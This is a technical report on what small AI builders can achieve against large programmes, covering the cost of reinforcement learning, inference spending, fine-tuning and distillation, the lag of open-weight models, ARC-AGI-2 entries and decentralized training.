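Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, started with a model of 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems. In the basic setup, the model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per training step, or 768 attempts in all. An attempt can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. A program checks the final answer and scores the attempt 1 or 0.

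The trainer then subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts from each score. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. The slightly changed model then attempts new problems.

If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 56 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but at a success rate of 0.1 per cent the chance is 1.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning on hard problems therefore works best on a model that already has some ability, which usually means one that was expensive to pre-train.

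Reinforcement learning also provides little training signal for the compute it uses. Pre-training gets an error signal from every token, while a reinforcement learning attempt of 14,000 tokens gets a single score. Chips also generate text less efficiently than they process it in training. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training.

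### How far more reinforcement learning helps

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours on one chip) measuring how the results improve with compute. For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, they fitted the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems kept out of training, and R₀ is its value at the start. A is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one comparison, B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the team's recommended recipe. At that value, reaching 90 per cent of the possible gain takes three times as much compute as reaching half of it, and reaching 99 per cent takes ten times as much. In pre-training, by contrast, halving the reducible loss takes something like 90 times the compute.

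So to get far ahead, a large programme has to raise the ceiling, not just run the same reinforcement learning for longer. Several changes raised it in the experiments, most of them compute-intensive: larger batches of problems, room for 32,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 14,000, and a larger model. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute and had a much higher ceiling.

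The software that generates the attempts and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update depends on the ratio between them. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with almost no extra compute. Anybody can copy this fix, though it mattered much less once the other parts of the ScaleRL recipe were in place.

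Smaller batches and shorter reasoning both looked better early in training but did worse later, so a researcher who stopped early would have chosen the wrong settings. The team, which used Nvidia's GB200 chips, leaves roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of its fits because the early results are too erratic. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026), reports that Google pays 900 million dollars a month for 110,000 chips of this generation, about twice the going short-term rate. At that short-term rate, near 5.60 dollars per chip per hour, the first 1,500 hours would cost about 8,400 dollars. A builder with 1,000 dollars would run out of money long before her measurements became useful.

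| Reinforcement learning | Model | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 1.5 billion parameters | 16,000 | 48,000 dollars |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 37 billion active parameters | 100,000 | 300,000 dollars |
| ScaleRL, longest run | 8 billion parameters | 100,000 | 560,000 dollars |
| Khatri and colleagues, whole study | several | more than 400,000 | more than 2.2 million dollars |

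The first two rows assume $3 an hour and the others $5.60. The study's compute split also resembles the companies', with its longest run using about a quarter of the total.

The team used that longest run to test the curve's predictions, fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extending it to 100,000. The results followed the extended curve closely. Three repeated runs suggest a margin of error of about 0.02 on the curve's ceiling. But doubling the compute is a modest extrapolation, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

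A low budget can be enough to make a small model competitive on some tasks. ProRL ran reinforcement learning on a mix of reasoning tasks for unusually long, and its 1.5-billion-parameter model matched larger models on some benchmarks. The training cost about $48,000, which a small builder could afford. VibeThinker, Weibo's small mathematics model, is a similar case. Both projects started from models that others had pre-trained and succeeded on chosen tasks, mostly ones with checkable answers, so they are not evidence that a small builder can produce the most capable general model.

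Large programmes have quickly expanded their reinforcement-learning compute. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

### Buying better answers

After training, more inference compute can improve results without changing the model. The user can let the model reason for longer, or have it try the same problem repeatedly and keep an attempt that passes a check. Someone with many chips can also run many copies at once, so that 68 attempts of 72 hours each would take three days instead of 204.

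Those numbers come from a test described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 that he considered difficult and important. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time, without internet access or human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

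Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | 405 and 1,384 dollars |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | 47 to 271 dollars |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | 154 to 249 dollars |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | 363 dollars |
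| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | 617 dollars |

The fourteen successful attempts cost less than 5,000 dollars in total. Nearly all the rest of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 attempts at 56 problems that yielded no solution. Someone who knew in advance which problems would be solved could have obtained all five solutions for about 1,600 dollars, but a large budget made it possible to find them without that knowledge.

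The extra spending achieved less than the rise from two solved problems to five suggests. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the test software used an older model's rates, which were about half the real ones. Attempts that hit the 300-dollar limit actually cost 545 to 572 dollars. The model also disproved problem 1 in the original run, but Epoch AI did not count it because the attempt cost 405 dollars, which was over the limit. The later attempts therefore added only two new problems, 548 and 571. The paper puts the original run at roughly 20,000 dollars, though at real prices it probably cost nearer 37,000. On either figure, the two additional problems cost more than 90,000 dollars each.

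Repeated failure does not prove that the model cannot solve a problem. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, three in a row will fail 30 per cent of the time. But if all 56 repeatedly attempted problems had been that easy, Epoch AI would have solved dozens of them, so most must be much harder for this model.

At 300 dollars an attempt and a 3 per cent success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom calculate a cost of about 10,000 dollars per solution, for results that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. A small builder could afford that, but she would be buying the use of a large programme's model, and her own training would have played no part in the result. The approach also depends on a reliable check that takes little work. Lean provides one, but arguments can become much longer when written in it. An OpenAI model's 18-page argument about distances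 between points in the plane grew to 1.2 million lines when others wrote it out in Lean.

Large programmes can also use models that nobody else has. As of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs that month. It is hard to judge how much of that success came from a better model and how much from more attempts, because companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their mathematical results.

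### AI systems that do AI research

The same advantage could apply to research on AI itself. A company with the best model can have many copies of it write code and run experiments, and use the results to build a better one.

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* (2026), Claude "led" less than 1 per cent of this work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Leading a task means carrying it out from start to finish under human supervision. AI either led or collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models did the rating.

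The 26 per cent share of the work does not directly measure how much faster research goes. Suppose those tasks had taken people as much time each as the rest, and now take them none. If people's time were the only limit, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Help with the remaining tasks would raise that figure. Supervision would lower it, and so would waiting for experiments, because agents need chips to test their ideas, however quickly they produce them. Some of the 26 per cent may also be work that Anthropic would not have bothered to do by hand.

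Whether such gains sustain themselves depends on how much further progress each improvement brings. Suppose each improvement leads to another r times as large. If r is less than 1, the process dies out, and the total gain is 1/(1 − r) times the first improvement. An r of 0.3 adds 43 per cent to the first gain, and an r of 0.5 doubles it. The process sustains itself only if r is 1 or more. Anthropic's index measures how much of the work Claude does and gives no value for r.

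Anthropic appears to be counting on a strong effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the filing as putting "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, at the core of the business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. A company seeking investors has a reason to describe its prospects this way. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gains from AI assistance were perhaps noticeable but not yet transformative, and expected that they would be within a few years. Most of the rise in Anthropic's index may have come after that judgement.

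Even a loop that dies out would widen the gap if only large programmes had it. They can use a new model before its release, run more copies of it, and test more of the ideas it generates. But they sell access to their models, so a small builder can now get research help that she could never have hired. Her gain may be larger than theirs, compared with what she could do alone two years ago.

Karpathy's autoresearch, which helped cut nanochat's training record by 11 per cent in March, is an example of this on one machine. An AI agent edits the code for training a small language model, runs a short trial, keeps the change if the result improves, and starts again. At about five minutes and 2 dollars a trial, a small builder could run 288 trials a day for 576 dollars, plus the cost of the agent. That is a serious research programme for one person, and the agent can keep testing small ideas that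 a person might tire of. But it chooses changes by their results after five minutes, and in the reinforcement-learning experiments the settings that did best early on sometimes fell behind later.

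## Building on models that others have trained

An agent can run 288 experiments a day on a nanochat-sized model, but the model stays small. Most small builders therefore skip pre-training and download a model that a larger organisation has already paid to train. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 as an open-weight model. Its training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, which would cost nearly 12 million dollars at the price per FLOP used earlier in this report. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 4, whose training took some 86 times as much compute, scores 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error.

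Someone who downloads Kimi K2.5 therefore starts with a model that scores roughly as high on this index as the one produced by the largest known training run of 2025, and she only has to pay for the changes she wants to make. But Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion total parameters and fills the memory of seven H100s even when compressed. Small builders usually start from models with 1 to 40 billion parameters, which are weaker but much easier to handle.

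### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers call the further training of an existing model fine-tuning. The builder collects examples of prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict the answers, as in pre-training. In full fine-tuning she adjusts all the parameters. The compute is cheap because the examples are few. Training a model of 8 billion parameters for three passes over 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes

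6 × 8 billion × 30 million ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

or about 3 dollars' worth.

Memory is the bigger obstacle. For each parameter, a standard training set-up stores the parameter itself (2 bytes), the correction computed from the current examples (2 bytes), and a more precise copy of the parameter with running averages of past corrections (12 bytes in total). At 16 bytes each, 8 billion parameters need 128 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80.

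Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. A Transformer's parameters sit mainly in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million parameters. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, 0.8 per cent as many as W. The builder trains only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

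Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters has seven such matrices, of various sizes, in each of its 32 layers. Adding rank-16 pairs to all of them gives 42 million trainable parameters, about half a per cent of the total. These need 0.7 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes each. If the builder compresses the frozen parameters to about half a byte each, they take up a little over 4 gigabytes. The job then fits on a gaming graphics card, with room for intermediate results.

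LoRA saves much less compute than memory. The error signal still has to pass back through the frozen matrices to reach A and B, so training takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. The method also limits how much the model can change. In a 2024 comparison on programming and mathematics, Dan Biderman and colleagues found that models trained with LoRA usually learned less than fully fine-tuned ones but also forgot less of what they could already do. LoRA therefore suits a builder who wants a different style, a fixed output format or one extra skill, but it is a poor way to teach a model a large body of new facts.

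### What cheap projects added

Three projects from 2025 illustrate what further training can achieve. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25 per cent. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

| Project | Starting model | Cost of further training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
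| s1 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | about 20 dollars | GPQA Diamond | 47.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion student | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | about 1,500 dollars | GPQA Diamond | 47.0% | 62.1% |
| VibeThinker | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 7,800 dollars | AIME 2025 | 4.3% | 74.4% |

Researchers at Stanford University, the University of Washington and two AI organisations built s1 by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 1,000 questions with step-by-step solutions generated by Google's Gemini. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or 7 chip-hours. In scores collected by Epoch AI, the starting model was already 22 points above guessing, and s1 was nearly 35 points above. The starting model therefore accounts for almost two thirds of s1's lead over guessing. Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, worth 7 million dollars, to pre-train Qwen2.5.

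The 20 dollars also don't cover selecting the 1,000 questions. The team started with 59,000, and training on all of them for comparison took 394 chip-hours, 56 times as many as the 20-dollar run. That is still only about 1,200 dollars, which a small builder can easily afford.

Subtracting the earlier score gives the starting model almost no credit for VibeThinker, Weibo's small mathematics model. This is misleading because Weibo relied on reinforcement learning, which needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Spending the same 7,800 dollars on a model with random parameters would not have produced a comparable model. By the formula for training compute, Alibaba's pre-training of a model this size on 18 trillion tokens cost about 320,000 dollars, some 40 times what Weibo spent.

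The gain was also narrow. Despite its success against Claude Opus 4 in mathematics and coding, VibeThinker scored only 46.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond, where Claude Opus 4 scored about 80. That gap may not matter to a builder who needs a mathematics solver, but it would matter to anyone who wants a general assistant.

### Distillation step by step

s1 is also a case of distillation, because Gemini wrote its training examples. In distillation, the developer gathers questions that cover the skills she wants to teach. A stronger model, the teacher, writes an answer to each question, including its intermediate reasoning. A program or another model discards answers that are wrong or unreadable. The developer then uses ordinary fine-tuning to train a weaker model, the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.

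Strictly speaking, as Epoch AI notes, distillation means something more demanding. In the original method, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose that after "the price" the teacher gives "rose" 60 per cent, "climbed" 30 and "fell" 10. A written answer contains only the word that the teacher happened to pick. The full list also tells the student that "climbed" would have been a good choice. Its loss for this token is

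−(0.6 × ln *p*(rose) + 0.3 × ln *p*(climbed) + 0.1 × ln *p*(fell))

where each *p* is the student's own probability. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Anyone can calculate them for an open-weight teacher, but companies that sell access to a closed model usually reveal few of them or none.

Either way, the student gets feedback on every token, unlike a model in reinforcement learning, so distillation can pass on a skill with much less compute than it took to develop.

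The best-known results are from DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek produced about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total, and used them to train Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. In the table below, MATH is a collection of competition problems, and the last column gives the compute cost of one pass over the 4 billion tokens, at 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond | One training pass |
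|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | – |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 1,500 dollars |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 670 dollars |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 340 dollars |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 70 dollars |

A small builder could afford any of these runs if someone gave her the training examples. How close the student comes to the teacher depends heavily on the test. The smallest student keeps 86 per cent of the teacher's score on MATH, but on GPQA Diamond it scores only 9 points above guessing, compared with 46 for the teacher. A likely reason is that competition problems reuse a limited set of techniques, while science questions also require facts, which a model has to store in its parameters. R1, the teacher, uses 37 billion parameters for each token but has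 671 billion in total, and even the largest student has only about a twentieth of that total.

DeepSeek reported these scores itself. In Epoch AI's collection, which relies mostly on outside testers, the 32-billion-parameter student does as well on GPQA Diamond as DeepSeek reported, at 62 per cent, but the 14-billion-parameter one gets 48 per cent, 11 points below DeepSeek's figure.

### How much compute distillation saves

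Distillation can cut the pre-training compute needed to match a larger model on MATH alone by several orders of magnitude. On GPQA Diamond, the reduction is only several-fold. Epoch AI suspects that narrow tests overstate the method's benefits and looks for evidence from broader ones.

Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, judging by their speed. Yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. The mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual recall.

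Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably cuts the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but not tenfold. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth. Epoch AI admits that the evidence is patchy. The evidence also mixes savings in tokens with savings in parameters, and it concerns companies with perhaps a tenth of their rivals' compute. For a small builder who trains from scratch, a fivefold saving would reduce a million-fold compute gap to 200,000-fold, which hardly helps. Distillation is useful to her mainly because she can apply it to a student that someone else has pre-trained.

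Student models also tend to learn what their developers test. A company that picks training questions to resemble a public benchmark will raise the model's score on that benchmark more than its usefulness, and buyers cannot easily tell the difference.

### How far open-weight models lag

How good a model a small builder can start from depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in score averaged 8 points (90 per cent interval 7 to 11).

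That method is lenient towards the open models. Because scores on the index are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark data. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of these trials. Requiring a strictly higher score lengthens the lag to six months. The 8-point gap is also about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so measured in points, the lag looks longer than four months.

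Many small builders cannot run the best open-weight models and are limited to what fits on a gaming card. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated this limit for Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost less than 2,500 dollars and has 29.8 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). Epoch AI allowed 6.6 gibibytes for the model's record of the text so far and 2 for other software. The remaining 21.2 can hold about 40 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each. With outputs of 20,000 tokens, which are common for reasoning models, the record grows to 15 gibibytes and the limit falls to about 25 billion parameters.

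Models within the 40-billion limit performed as well as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6 or 7 months on three measures that rely on fixed tests, but 12 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

As of late October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer estimates for open-weight models in general, but not for gaming cards. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured the lag in cyber capabilities.

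| What was compared | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models on one gaming card, four measures | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Open-weight models, Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Open-weight models, AISI's cyber tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open-weight models, Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

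The results differ partly because the tests differ, so the table isn't evidence that the lag is growing. AISI found that the lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months measured in earlier tests.

These lags measure how long a small builder has to wait before she can download a given level of capability, not what she can create herself. The leading open-weight models come from companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, whose research budgets are far larger than hers.

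### What the benchmarks miss

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its four-month figure probably understates the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores. Large companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, and the index excludes models without enough public results.

Long tasks appear to widen the gap too. In AISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer tasks, where a model must move through a simulated network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. A developer or company that needs reliable help with a week's work will therefore probably wait longer than someone who asks single questions.

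A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. By the measure in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 within 3.4 months. It scored 51 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but Claude Fable 5 already had 60. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

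For some purposes, however, a model does not have to be the best available. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, which was half a year behind the frontier, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly 1,000 dollars each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so an attacker had to finish before the next software update.

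### Dependence on large programmes

A builder who starts from another organisation's model depends on that organisation to keep releasing new ones. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in 2024 titled *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, yet in April 2026 his company, Meta, released its Muse Spark model without open weights. Meta said it planned to offer open versions eventually. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu moved in the other direction with ERNIE 4.5, giving up its commitment to closed models and citing DeepSeek's success as a reason.

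A company cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. If all open releases stopped tomorrow, small builders could go on fine-tuning the models they have. But their starting point would stay fixed while frontier models improved, so a lag of four months would grow to a year and then two.

Companies may also restrict the strongest closed models, which matters to anyone who wants to train other models on their outputs or use them for research. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers. Anthropic has also restricted access to Claude Mythos, whose preview version AISI counts among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. There are good safety reasons for such limits, but the limits add to the lag in the fields where the newest models are furthest ahead.

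Models that are open to anyone usually still come with restrictions on their use. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and in 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of doing so with Claude. A small builder who distils from a closed model therefore risks losing her account. She can instead use an open-weight teacher whose licence allows distillation, as R1's does, though it will be some months behind the closed models.

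### Can an individual lead on one task?

ARC-AGI-2 is a good test of this claim because both individuals and large companies have worked on it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, apply it to a new grid, and get every cell right within two attempts. At least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle.

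On 3 February 2026 the organisers announced that Johan Land, an independent researcher, had the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2, 72.9 per cent, compared with 54.2 per cent for the best single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes his system, which asks commercial models for up to 29 solutions to each puzzle. For some solutions the models read the grids as text, for some they read them as slightly distorted pictures, and for others they write a program that transforms the input grid into the output grid. If the early solutions agree, the system stops. Otherwise it puts all the solutions, with their reasoning, into one very long prompt and asks GPT-5.2 to pick the best two. It does this three times, gives two points to each first choice and one to each second choice, and submits the two grids with the most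 points.

The judging step is meant to find a correct solution even when most of the solutions are wrong. On a hard puzzle, most of them often share the same mistake, so a majority vote would select the wrong answer. On the public puzzles, judging solved seven more of the 167 test grids than voting did. Land also found that detailed instructions made results worse because they made the models' reasoning more alike.

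All this took skill, but Land did not train a model. GPT-5.2 produced 21 of the 29 solutions and did all the judging. On its own, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 per cent at 1.90 dollars a puzzle. Land's system scored 20 points higher but cost 38.99 dollars a puzzle, about 20 times as much. At that rate, the 120 puzzles of the official test cost about 4,700 dollars, which a small builder could pay.

He also depended on how the companies' services worked. In his own run on the public puzzles, 84 per cent of his requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of usage limits, timeouts or server errors. For the official test, a privacy setting at OpenAI switched off the tools that let the models run and correct their programs.

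By 12 February, nine days after the announcement, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent, up from 45.1 for an earlier preview. Land had predicted that the advantage of any fixed system over its best single model would probably shrink as the models improved. His method would also work with better models, so an individual might retake the lead, but only by using models from companies that can adopt the same idea.

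In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system from the start-up Poetiq. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 per cent and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. They expect companies to build general versions of such methods into their own products. They point out that the approach works only if the underlying model already has enough knowledge of the field, which small builders cannot supply.

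Scores drop steeply when the builder has to do more of the training. Chollet and colleagues organise a yearly competition in which entrants cannot call commercial models. In 2025 the best of 1,455 teams scored 24 per cent, at 20 cents a puzzle, by taking a pre-trained model and training it further on each puzzle's examples.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, built her Tiny Recursive Model without using a pre-trained model. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the model, which has 7 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as a small language model. It makes up for its size by repetition. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both as lists of numbers. The network revises the notes six times, then the answer once. It runs this cycle three times per round for 16 rounds, which makes 336 passes through the same two layers.

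She trained a separate version for each of two puzzle sets, ARC-AGI-2 and its easier predecessor, ARC-AGI-1. Each version learned from roughly 1,000 to 1,300 puzzles, with 1,000 variants of every puzzle made by swapping the colours or turning, flipping or shifting the grid. A training run took around three days on four H100s, which would cost about 860 dollars to rent. The model solved 44.6 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.3 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9, but Grok 4 scored 16. For less than 1,000 dollars, a model trained from scratch beat several systems from large programmes at one chosen task, though not the best of them. GPT-5.2 beat her model by a wide margin two months later.

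More compute would not easily have improved the model. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers, accuracy on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles fell from 87.4 to 79.5 per cent, because the larger network memorised its 1,000 training examples. With so little data, a company would not have gained much by spending a billion dollars on the same method. The model is also extremely narrow. The version that did best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes in another test. The language models she compared it with scored zero on the Sudoku puzzles, but a short conventional program can solve any Sudoku, so nobody needs a neural network for the task.

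Later work on these tiny networks has brought much more progress on the easier puzzles than on the harder ones. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) replaced the separate answer and notes with a single state, part of which changes quickly and part slowly. That raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 by 5.4 points, to 50 per cent, but on ARC-AGI-2 by only half a point, to 8.3 per cent. The paper appeared thirteen months after Jolicoeur-Martineau's. In the first four of those months, large programmes went from 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, with Grok 4, to 84.6 per cent, with Gemini 3 Deep Think.

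## Pooling many small computers over the internet

Small builders who don't want to depend on someone else's pre-trained model could in principle connect their computers and pre-train one together. A frontier-size model is too large to train on one home machine. Training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes. A gaming card such as the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so one copy of the model would fill 500 cards, which would cost about $1.2 million. The cards would also have to exchange data constantly over home connections, which are tens of thousands of times slower than the fastest links inside a data centre.

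### Why ordinary training needs fast connections

Data-parallel training is the simplest way to share the work. Every machine holds a full copy of the model, processes a different portion of the text and calculates a correction for every parameter. The machines then average their corrections, apply the same change to every copy and move on to the next portion. At every step, each machine therefore has to send and receive as many numbers as the model has parameters.

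Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and about 235,000 training steps. At 32 bits per number, sending and receiving one set of corrections takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹³ bits

A typical home upload speed is 60 megabits per second, at which one step takes eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

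Ordinary training also stops when any machine fails. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, note that Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, even though Meta controlled the chips. Home computers drop out far more often.

### Fewer and smaller messages

*DiLoCo* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a way to communicate less often. Each machine starts with the same parameters θ and trains alone for H steps, called inner steps, which give it slightly different parameters θₘ. The M machines then calculate their average change,

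Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

and use it for one outer step, which updates the shared model. In the simplest version the new model is θ − Δ, the average of all the copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, so that each outer step also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. All the machines then copy the new model and start again. With 500 inner steps they communicate 500 times less often, which would cut Epoch AI's 5,000 years to ten.

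*Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) describes how to hide part of the remaining delay. The machines begin the next inner steps while they are still exchanging the previous results, and apply the averaged change late.

They can also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a 72-billion-parameter model whose contributors divided their changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each. Each of these took 2 bits for a rough value and 12 for its position in the block, so the saving was

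(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146-fold

Each contributor recorded what it had left out and added most of it to its next message, so small changes that kept recurring were eventually sent. Together with 30 inner steps between messages, this reduced communication about 4,400-fold, enough to cut 5,000 years to little more than one.

### The cost in compute

While the machines train separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging them is not quite as good as training one model throughout. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss for models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. With eight copies, loss was 3.9 per cent higher than with ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1 per cent higher for the largest. Judging by how fast loss fell with model size in the same experiments,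 these gaps are equivalent to losing about half of the compute for the smallest model and a fifth for the largest.

Epoch AI compares eight copies with a single copy trained by DiLoCo, and puts the penalty at a 1.5-fold cut in compute. If the penalty keeps growing at the same rate with every doubling, then for 10,000 nodes it is

1.5^(ln 10,000 / ln 8) ≈ 6-fold

The sixfold estimate is only a rough guess, because it extends a trend measured over three doublings to more than thirteen. It may be too high for big models, given how much the penalty shrank with size, but it also leaves out any harm from compression. Even a sixfold penalty would be small next to the other difficulties, because a pool of 10,000 well-equipped nodes would be far bigger than any that has existed.

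### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo does not reduce the memory each node needs, since every node still holds a complete copy of the model. Covenant-72B's contributors each had to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the memory problem with a model made of many specialised parts, called experts, which are spread across the nodes.

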